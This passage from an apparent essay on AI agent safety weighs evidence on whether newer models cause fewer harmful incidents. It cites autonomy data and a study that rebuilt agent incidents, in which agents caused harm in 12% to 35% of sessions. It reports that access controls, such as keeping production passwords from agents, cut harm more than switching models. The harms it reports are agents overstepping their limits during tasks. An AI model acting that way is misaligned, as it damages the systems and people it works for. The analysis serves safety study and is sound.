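Some evidence from agents in use supports the objection. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. In Wang and colleagues' rebuilds of incidents, older or weaker models reproduced 23 incidents that none of the five main models repeated. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on a subset of the rebuilds, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models.

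The same study also gives a reason to doubt that better models will be enough. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. The five models were all recent, so the 2% doesn't measure what several years of progress could do. But it suggests that a company choosing among current models would reduce harm more by keeping production passwords away from the agent than by switching models.
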